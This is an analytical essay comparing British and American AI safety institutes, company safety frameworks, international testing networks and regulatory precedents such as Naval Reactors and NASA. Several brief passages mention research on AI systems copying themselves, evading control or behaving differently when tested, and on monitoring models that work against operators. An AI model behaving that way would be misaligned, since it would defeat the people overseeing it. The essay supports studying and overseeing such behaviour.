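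By 2026 AISI had more money, better access, a stronger reputation and closer ties to the head of government than CAISI. Each of these advantages helped it get the others, which makes the causes hard to separate. The order of events offers some guidance, because Sunak backed the taskforce and gave it £100 million before it had produced any findings, and the reputation that persuaded his successors came later. But his backing didn't guarantee success, and the people he recruited deserve some of the credit for what the money achieved.

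### National security as shelter

AISI has moved closer to the security services since 2025. When Kyle renamed it, he told Parliament that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. It also gained a team that studies criminal misuse with the Home Office. This work probably protects the institute, because even politicians who dislike regulation would find it hard to object to testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

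The American centre has also tried to protect itself by emphasising national security. H.R. 9363 would have it test for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, consult the intelligence agencies and compare American models with those of foreign adversaries. The bill's unanimous support suggests that this emphasis wins support in Congress. But the emphasis did not keep a director in post or get the centre's reports published. Since both institutes adopted it, it can't explain much of the difference between them, though it may explain why neither government closed its institute altogether.

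Working with security agencies helps protect AISI, but its staff may also pick up those agencies' habit of secrecy. AISI already shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing a detailed account of how to get weapon instructions out of a chatbot would be dangerous. But outside researchers cannot check findings they never see, and the public cannot tell whether ministers acted on them.

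### Did the new names change the work?

Kyle said the name "AI Security Institute" better described what the staff had always done. In the statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of his department would handle. Some people who cared about bias saw this as a retreat. Others worried that "security" would come to mean only hackers and terrorists, and that the institute would stop studying whether AI systems might escape human control.

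The second fear has not come true so far. Kyle acknowledged in his statement that risks might come "from the models themselves". In late 2026 the institute still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade control. It also studies how AI systems influence people's views. Irving's last job there included much of this work. He had helped start a team on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and then split it into several teams as the subject grew.

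So the British change of name looks more like adaptation than a loss of purpose. The institute dropped a word that had become politically awkward and gained allies in the security services without abandoning its hardest research, which resembles the outward conformity that Prasad described. The change may still have had a drawback, since work on crime now competes with work on loss of control for the same staff, and ministers can see the results of the crime work sooner.

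The American centre's change to "Standards and Innovation" was bigger than the British institute's change to "Security", because security still involves preventing harm, while innovation is what the American government wanted anyway. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the American centre's mission statement changed along with its name. But the centre continued its safety work under that name, publishing reports on the safety of AI systems until it suddenly stopped in 2026. We can infer even less about the centre from its later change to "Super Intelligence", because Trump imposed the term on the whole executive branch.

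Congress may restore some of the original purpose. The House Science Committee amended H.R. 9363 to include research on explaining and interpreting what AI systems do. According to the committee's record of the session, another amendment would have the centre assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Many people who worry about loss of control consider this one of the most important things to watch. The committee chose "security" for the centre's name, as Britain had.

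In both countries, the institute's name has been a poor indication of its work. It would be more informative to know which tests the staff added or dropped this year, and whether they could publish an unwelcome result. CAISSI's silence since the summer is therefore more worrying than either of its new names.

### Does closeness to the head of government protect or capture?

Both institutes moved closer to their head of government in the second half of 2026. Supporters of the American change told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The new arrangement could prolong the halt in publishing but probably did not cause it. Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the former officials described the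 arrangement as recent.

Being close to the president hurt the US Digital Service, whose place in the White House made it a convenient base for Elon Musk's cuts. CAISI would be less useful to a president who wanted to repurpose it, because it has few staff and no power over other agencies. Its main asset is its credibility. A president could use a favourable CAISI report to reassure people about a model, but the report would reassure them only as long as they believed the staff had been free to write an unfavourable one.

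AISI has had Downing Street's support from the start, so its move in July changed less. The Government Digital Service belonged to the same science department as AISI, but when Burnham broke the department up, he sent the service to the culture department. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a former manager at the service who saw "no common ground" between it and the culture department, and who worried about staff who had been in three departments in three years. AISI avoided this because the prime minister wanted it nearby, an advantage the digital service had also once had.

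AISI now shares the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet with Burnham's AI Taskforce, which aims to use AI to improve public services and grow the economy. Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, advises the taskforce on security, which gives AISI a chance to raise problems before the government adopts a system widely. But the arrangement could become a problem, because the people who want to announce a deal with an AI company work in the same office as the people who test that company's models.

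There is no sign yet that this has silenced the institute. In September, two months after the move, it published its unfavourable findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is reasonable evidence against capture, but the findings embarrassed an American company rather than the British government. A better test will come when AISI finds a serious fault in a system that the taskforce has just brought into hospitals or benefit offices.

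If the prime minister wanted to suppress such a finding, the law would probably not stop him. AISI seems to have no statute of its own. Kyle said in late 2024 that he wanted legislation to make it a separate body at arm's length from ministers, but the government had not passed any by the time he left the post in September 2025. The institute still calls itself a research organisation within a government department. Sunak created it with an announcement, Kyle renamed it with a written statement, and Burnham moved it as part of a reorganisation, so a future prime minister could probably close it just as easily.

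## Does safety competence spread beyond the groups that hold it?

If a future prime minister closed AISI, some of what its staff have learned would survive elsewhere. Several of them have already taken that knowledge to other jobs, other governments have opened similar institutes, and more than 240 people have contributed to its testing software. Company safety frameworks have also spread, from one company in 2023 to twelve. But the number of institutes and frameworks doesn't measure competence, because a government can open an institute or a company can publish a framework without employing anyone who could test a model properly.

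### Where AISI's people go

Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, has risen furthest in government. When he left the institute in August 2025, he became responsible for AISI and "AI opportunities" at the science department, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. A year later he took charge of Burnham's AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). He had earlier worked on Brexit, on Covid strategy and in the prime minister's private office, so he probably can't test a model himself. But he has run an institute that tests models, and should know what to ask before a hospital buys an AI system.

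Jade Leung, who built up AISI's technical research, advised the prime minister for a little over a year. She left that role and her post as the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that she will also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University and that the government will appoint another adviser. The prime minister's office will keep the skill she brought only if the new adviser can also judge a test result.

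Others have left government. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning AI systems far more intelligent than people. Tom Reed, who introduced Irving on the 80,000 Hours podcast, used to work on AISI's tests of unreleased models. Brigit Goebelbecker, previously a strategist at AISI, became the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October (Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). David Krueger, one of AISI's founding research directors, teaches in Montreal and has founded an organisation called Evitable.

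Irving is clearly taking his ability to Resolution, because he will continue the same kind of research there. But other members of AISI's alignment team are joining him, so AISI is losing some of the ability that Resolution gains. Roll worried that pockets of effectiveness drain talent from the rest of the state, but in this case AISI is the pocket, and it is losing people. They may also be harder to replace because ministers find the results of their work hardest to see.

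Company pay, however, gives staff a reason to leave AISI. Someone on its top ordinary salary of £145,000 who refuses a company's offer of £1 million gives up £855,000 a year. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", according to the *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, which suggests they expect to leave. If AISI had 100 specialists who each stayed two years on average, it would have to replace about 50 a year, but after ten years there would be about 500 former staff. The field is so small that this many people could raise the standard of work elsewhere.

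Whether they do depends on where they go, and there seem to be no published data on that. The people named above are a poor sample, because companies don't usually announce it when a researcher joins a product team. Someone who moves alone to an ordinary department may also achieve little there, if McDonnell is right about what happens to scattered officials.

### Institutes in other countries

Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar bodies. Interest grew after AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI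 security, minister says* (2026).

Budgets and staff numbers would help show how serious these governments are, but comparable figures are scarce. The Star calls AISI one of the largest and best-funded efforts of its kind, so most of the others presumably have less money and fewer staff. Their output is more informative.

| Country | Evidence of its own work |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Its own testing platform, Moonshot; a leading part in joint tests; a guide to testing whole AI systems and not just the models inside them |
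| Japan | A leading part in two joint tests |
| Canada | A part in joint testing; a paper on what testers should publish and what they should withhold |
| France | A part in joint testing; a paper on what to test first when time and computing power are short |
| Australia | Work on joint tests by the national science agency, CSIRO, and others before the new centre opened |

Singapore has the strongest evidence of ability, because it built a tool and used it to run tests. The Canadian and French papers are sensible. France's institute, for example, advises testers to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. But a good paper on testing is weak evidence that its authors can find a dangerous fault in a new model.

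These institutes may also have had little chance to show their competence. Anthropic did not let any of them test Mythos, for example. An institute that never receives an unreleased model will look like a case of isomorphic mimicry even if its staff are excellent, and they may lose their skills after a few years without practice.

### The international network

Nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a network of AI safety institutes since November 2024. China and India are not members. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the Singapore AISI, their technical experts met every week and recorded choices that can change a model's score, such as the randomness and maximum length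 of its answers. They also ran the tests on both Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, and Britain's equivalent, Inspect.

This kind of work probably teaches more than a summit does. A tester who gets a different score from a colleague abroad has to find out why, and in doing so learns things neither would have thought to write in a guide. The central bankers Johnson describes learned partly in the same way, by meeting and working with foreign colleagues, though they had much longer.

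Later exercises involved more countries. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models keep to safety rules in different languages, with institutes from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes Australia's part and does not list the United States as a participant. The same three countries led a third exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as the department explains in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The language tests show what AISI can gain from its imitators, since a British team would find it hard to judge a model's answers in Swahili or Korean.

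In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to a British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide for outside testers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and keep proper logs. Members plan to work on agents next.

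One critical assessment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. That seems too harsh, since the American centre hosted the December meeting and the other members ran tests without it. But the centre describes its purpose in the network partly as promoting American interests (NIST (2026)), and the guide presents testing mainly as a way for businesses and governments to adopt AI with confidence (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026)). Members have agreed on how to measure a model, which is easier than agreeing on how to respond to an alarming result.

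### Inspect, AISI's testing software

Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* (2024) that "there was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be." AISI has since published one, the Engineering Playbook, which describes how to run tests, contain untrusted code, record the use of companies' models, and find enough computing power. The institute hopes other organisations will use it for "building their own AISI".

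The playbook builds on Inspect, which AISI made freely available in May 2024. Researchers use Inspect to give a model a series of tasks, score the results and log everything the model does. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. Free software often goes unused, so the evidence that others rely on Inspect matters more than its release.

The best evidence comes from Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo tried AISI's Inspect for three months, then decided to retire its own system and build all new tests on Inspect. METR built its testing platform on Inspect and sends improvements back, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The American centre and the research institute RAND use Inspect Evals.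 Researchers elsewhere have extended Inspect in ways that AISI may not have planned. *Inspect Robots* (2026), for instance, applies the approach to physical robots.

These users are mostly specialists, so Inspect has spread furthest among people who were already competent. It saves them months of engineering, but it can't give a beginner the judgement to interpret a score. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of Inspect Evals, points out that researchers can run a test successfully even when drawing a conclusion from the result still depends on what the test's maintainers happen to know. *READY or Not* (2026), which uses Inspect to study AI agents in businesses, also treats running a test as a separate problem from deciding how much human oversight an agent needs.

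Inspect might outlast AISI. Its creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, which now develops it with the institute. Since May 2026, people who write new tests have kept them in their own repositories and listed them in a shared register. But its upkeep has had little funding. The group that maintains Inspect Evals, a collection that several of the main testers in the field use, asked donors for $50,000 to keep going while it looked for other funding (Manifund's *Inspect Evals*). That is less than a thousandth of AISI's annual budget.

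### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Irving helped check the technical wording of the agreement in his first few days at AISI. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits companies to setting limits on risk in advance, keeping their models below them, and giving the work enough staff and money. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published a framework, so about eight of the twenty had not.

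*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

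A hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found across the study's twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent. Every framework is public, so a company could quickly copy its rivals' best clauses, but the typical company has copied about a third of what is available. Ignorance can't explain this, and the most likely reason is that companies copy the clauses that are easy for them to follow.

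The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

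| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Reviewers' view of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | The most detailed, with a named officer and outside reviews |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Unclear who can decide to stop a release |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Gives the board no power over releases |
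| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | None published |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Names nobody to make the decision |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | None published |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None published |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Two of the indicators, whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, are also rather odd measures of safety. But the gap between the top three and the rest is large, and it also appeared in the previous edition, when the same three got C+ or C and the others got Ds (Fortune (2025)).

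The reviewers worried most about companies weakening their existing promises. Safety frameworks have spread, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped the most demanding commitment in them, a pledge to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic now says it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies are in much the same position as Geddes's political parties, which lose votes if they give up patronage while their rivals keep it.

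Neither assessment can show how far companies follow their frameworks. The 2025 study scored only the text, and the index relies on public information and on companies' own answers, which could not be checked. The few known cases are mixed. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 after deciding that a model might have reached a threshold in its framework. But it also told the institute that outside testing of a model had finished only after the company had used the model widely in-house for a period.

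### Have ordinary ministries and product teams learned anything?

There is little evidence that safety competence spreads beyond these groups. AISI ran exercises and briefings across the British government in 2025 to prepare officials for new AI capabilities (Beaumont, *Our 2025 year in review*, 2025). In April 2026, when AISI had just found Mythos much better at hacking than any earlier model, ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger of AI-assisted hacking (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). In both cases other parts of government used AISI's knowledge. That is valuable, but it would not make them better at producing such findings themselves if the institute closed.

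The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes how government departments tried out uses of AI in public services and learned from early projects. People who run such trials get better at adopting AI and may notice when a system gives bad advice, but they would not learn how to tell whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

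The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one. AISI was changing directors and moving to a different department that summer, which may explain the delay. Still, the delay suggests that a small institute cannot teach everyone who wants to learn from it while also testing every new model.

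Companies offer one better example of safety competence spreading. When AISI began research on how to contain an AI system that might work against its operators, no developer had such defences, so the researchers had to simulate them. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using software that monitors what their models do, but he doesn't say that AISI's research was the cause. OpenAI now expects ordinary researchers to follow a rule that an alarm normally pauses work, though they could do so without understanding why the alarm went off.

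Businesses that only use AI seem to be further behind. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, argues that these businesses need their own safety staff, because many failures appear only once a model has access to real data and can act on it. The essay compares this with banking, where American regulators have since 2011 expected banks to have independent staff challenge the mathematical models they use, even those built by others. It cites a survey of more than 670 professionals in which about 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, but roughly half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. These people may be able to write a very good AI policy but not to test whether a system complies with it.

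### Are independent organisations a better route?

Irving argues that company safety teams pursue too narrow a range of strategies, which is one reason to work outside companies. He accepts that some research needs a company's full training process or full access to the internals of its newest model. But people who work at companies are naturally good at that research, and he thinks they come to see it as the part that matters most. Shared culture and some groupthink narrow the range further.

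Relying on a single approach could lower the chance that alignment succeeds. Suppose five companies all use the same approach, which has a 30 per cent chance of working. If it fails for one company it fails for all of them, so the chance of success is still 30 per cent. If five organisations instead used different approaches, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). In reality the approaches might share a flaw, such as assuming that a model's stated reasoning is honest, which would shrink this advantage.

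The usual reply is that outsiders can't see enough. Even AISI, which is better placed than almost any other outsider, doesn't learn how the leading models are trained. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader asked Burnham about it in Parliament (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* had noted in April that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access.

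How much safety researchers need access to a lab's models and records depends on their work. A mathematician studying whether a training method could be safe needs no confidential information, and a tester can learn a lot from models that anyone can download. But someone assessing whether an unreleased model is dangerous needs access to that model, and preferably to its training records. Independent organisations also have no say in whether a model is released, while a safety group inside the company might, so the two are not really substitutes.

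*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which outside assessors would work inside the company. They could compare its public statements with its internal documents, try to break into the systems that protect its models, and check whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. This would solve much of the problem of access, but it could weaken the assessors' independence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already doubt how independent some outside testers of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are, because the companies offer to pay them. Assessors who also needed the company's permission to enter the building would have another reason to stay on good terms with it.

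## What could make safety competence outlast its patrons?

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion office, known as Naval Reactors, is the strongest precedent for safety competence outlasting the people who built it. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the office for about three decades. He interviewed its officers himself, and when the Navy passed him over for promotion, his allies in Congress intervened. Naval Reactors kept its powers and standards after the government made him retire in January 1982, aged 82, although Weber would have expected such an office to struggle without its founder.

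### How Naval Reactors outlived its founder

On 1 February 1982 President Ronald Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the "structure, policies, and practices" of Rickover's programme. The order addresses several causes of decay (Reagan Library, 1982). The director serves for eight years, and the secretaries of energy and the Navy can end the term early only if both agree. The director heads an office in each department and has direct access to both secretaries, so the loss of one patron leaves another. Candidates must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, which stops a president from appointing a loyalist who lacks it. The selection, training and posting of the people who run the reactors also needs the director's agreement.

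A later president could have revoked the order until October 1984, when Congress made it law that the order would stay in force "until changed by law" (US Code, 2012). Congress re-enacted the same words in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). An American president therefore can't remove the fixed term of the director of Naval Reactors by decree, as Turkey's president could with his central bank governor's.

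Six directors served between Rickover's departure and January 2024, for an average of seven years each. The three heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team averaged seven months. One of the six directors, John Richardson, served less than three years of his term before becoming head of the whole Navy.

By 2003 the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), and about two decades of that record came after Rickover left. The record alone is limited evidence, because if accidents happened at random an average of once every 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 5,500 without one. A comparison with the Soviet navy is more persuasive. The Soviets used similar technology for the same purpose and had several fatal reactor accidents,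 including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during refuelling in 1985. But the Soviet Union was also poorer and in more of a hurry, so the design of the American office can't explain the whole difference.

The board also described habits that the order doesn't mention. Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, so a new engineer can find out why a rule exists before trying to relax it. Senior headquarters staff regularly take jobs in the field. If nobody at a meeting disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for objections themselves. Between 1996 and 2003, the office taught more than 5,000 of its people about another agency's accident, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

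### Why the design may not work for AI

Reagan's order preserved an office, Naval Reactors, that had been competent for decades. No AI safety group has had that long to build competence. If Congress gave the head of a new institute the same eight-year term and two bosses, the institute would have Naval Reactors' structure immediately but might take many years to become as competent.

The Navy also badly wants its reactors to be safe. An accident could kill a crew and close foreign ports to American ships, so an admiral who overruled the director would be risking his own fleet. AI companies have a weaker reason to hold back a dangerous model that customers like.

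Naval Reactors has more power than any safety team at an AI company. It designs the reactors, approves them and trains the crews, and the Columbia board noted that the engineers responsible for the technical requirements there are also responsible for safety. The nearest equivalent at a company would be a head of safety who also ran model training. That might be a good idea, but few chief executives would agree to it.

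The pace of AI development and the pay at AI companies are further obstacles. A submarine's reactor stays in service for decades, so a written reason for a requirement stays useful for just as long, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. Power stations hire former Navy operators, but they don't offer them the millions that AI companies have offered AISI's staff.

Strong protection also has a drawback, because outsiders who can't easily weaken an office can't easily correct it either. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting tens of thousands of dollars' worth of gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

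A government could still easily copy some of the design. It could require the head of its AI institute to have technical experience, and require two ministers to agree before the head is dismissed. The House bill on CAISI includes neither requirement.

### NASA before and after *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. NASA engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that might have shown it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the safety staff in the key meetings were "largely silent".

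The board blamed this partly on how safety work was funded. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers whose work they judged. Lines of authority were also confused. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center answered to the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

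NASA had known about the problem for at least seventeen years. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a presidential commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA opened a new office within months, but its head did not get direct authority, and the programmes still paid for most safety work. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it. In 1999 another review found the safety organisation was still not independent enough. This is isomorphic mimicry in one of the world's most technically able organisations, so it evidently doesn't happen only in weak states.

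The board asked for an independent technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", Spaceflight Now reported. A manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would then need permission from someone who was not responsible for the schedule.

At first NASA did roughly what the board had asked. Its chief engineer gave "warrants" to respected experts, each responsible for a system such as the orbiter or for an engineering discipline. Headquarters paid for this work from a common pool. The warrant holders did not report to programme managers and had equal authority with them on questions of human safety.

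The arrangement lasted about a year. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, then moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, where chief engineers exercised it through the directors of the field centres. Programme managers still could not change safety requirements themselves, and disputes could still reach the administrator. NASA also kept its Engineering and Safety Center, set up after the accident to run independent tests. So the independent authority survived in a weaker form, closer to the engineers and less separate from the organisation it was meant to check.

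It is hard to tell whether this was a mistake. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of doing so anyway. Griffin's version can be defended on much the same grounds as putting safety staff in OpenAI's product teams. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty because it was not confident in the thrusters, which suggests that its engineers could still stop a crewed flight.

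NASA's experience suggests judging an AI company by whether the people who want a model released also set the safety budget, and by who can waive a failed test. Outsiders don't know either of these things about OpenAI, for example.

### Legal duties on companies

A law can require a company to do safety work, no matter which team does it. If the company dissolves the team, it must still give the government the result. This mainly addresses the loss of a patron, because a new chief executive who loses interest can no longer simply drop the work.

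California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model no later than its release. A report as late as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. They may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, and must give staff a way to report one anonymously.

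SB 53 is weak because each company writes its own framework. A company can remove a demanding promise if it publishes and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped companies from abandoning their pledges to pause. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns in about 13 minutes.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise to put named people in charge of managing risk and to give them enough staff, money and computing power. Of all these rules, this commitment comes closest to protecting a safety team as well as its task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.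 Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Act also has stronger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

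Even so, a company can meet such duties with a long document and little skill. NASA had plenty of safety paperwork when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The law will preserve competence only if somebody in the government can tell a good test from a bad one.

### Can the EU AI Office enforce its rules?

That job belongs to the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission. It can demand documents and interview company staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began.

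The office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 about half a year before the first rules for advanced models applied in August 2025, and only about 30 of those worked on the Act. The total eventually passed 140, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that just over 40 staff were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

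That unit has to deal with every major AI company in the world. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published just before the powers took effect, gave a slightly lower staff figure of 36. Eight think tanks have since asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. AISI can offer up to about $195,000, though EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap. The office has still attracted good people, including a researcher each from Oxford, Google and AISI. Senior posts were harder to fill. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having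 neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up.

Hiring rules make the problem worse. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants must know two EU languages, pass the EU's standard recruitment tests and be EU citizens, whereas AISI can hire a Harvard graduate from the United States. Contracts last one year at first and six at most. A unit of 40 people on such contracts would lose about seven a year even if everyone stayed the full six years, often just as they had become most useful.

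The Act also generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell into a grey area, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The article also reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because of the possible economic cost. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, so its actual autonomy depends on them. It has legal powers that AISI lacks but fewer skilled staff, and a government that wanted both would have to pay for them.

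### Company boards and trusts

Some companies have set up a body above the chief executive with the power to block a release or replace management. This is meant to protect safety work if the chief executive stops supporting it.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the Superalignment team closed. Altman sat on it until September 2024, when it became a board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep this power.

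The committee's known decisions are modest. It reviewed OpenAI's safety practices, recommended changes including its own independence, and examined the o1 model's test results before release. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Saachi Jain, an employee, explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is unclear what part the committee played. A committee that meets occasionally also depends on staff to tell it what is wrong, which makes it a poor substitute for a strong safety team.

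Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds special shares that entitle it to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are ordinary choices for a technology company's board, and they don't show what the trust would do in a dispute.

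The best test so far is Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause. Under its own policy, the board had to consult the trust before changing the safety framework. Either the trustees accepted the change or they could not prevent it, and outsiders don't know which. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic gave shareholders this power in case the trust turned out badly, but they could also use it if the trust did its job and cost them money.

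Such powers can fail in practice, as they did for OpenAI's old board. It had the undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman when it did so in November 2023, but he was back within days because the staff and investors wanted him. To win such a fight, a board needs a reason it can explain in public and allies who will accept the consequences, which is close to Carpenter's view of how agencies gain autonomy.

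### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator keeps its skills when an AI company breaks up its own safety team. It can also say things an employee would hesitate to say. METR, the best-known outside evaluator, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models.

AI companies limit METR's work by controlling its access and what it can publish. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI answered detailed questions about how it made the model, which gave METR much better evidence than before. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may also make employees less willing to talk to outsiders.

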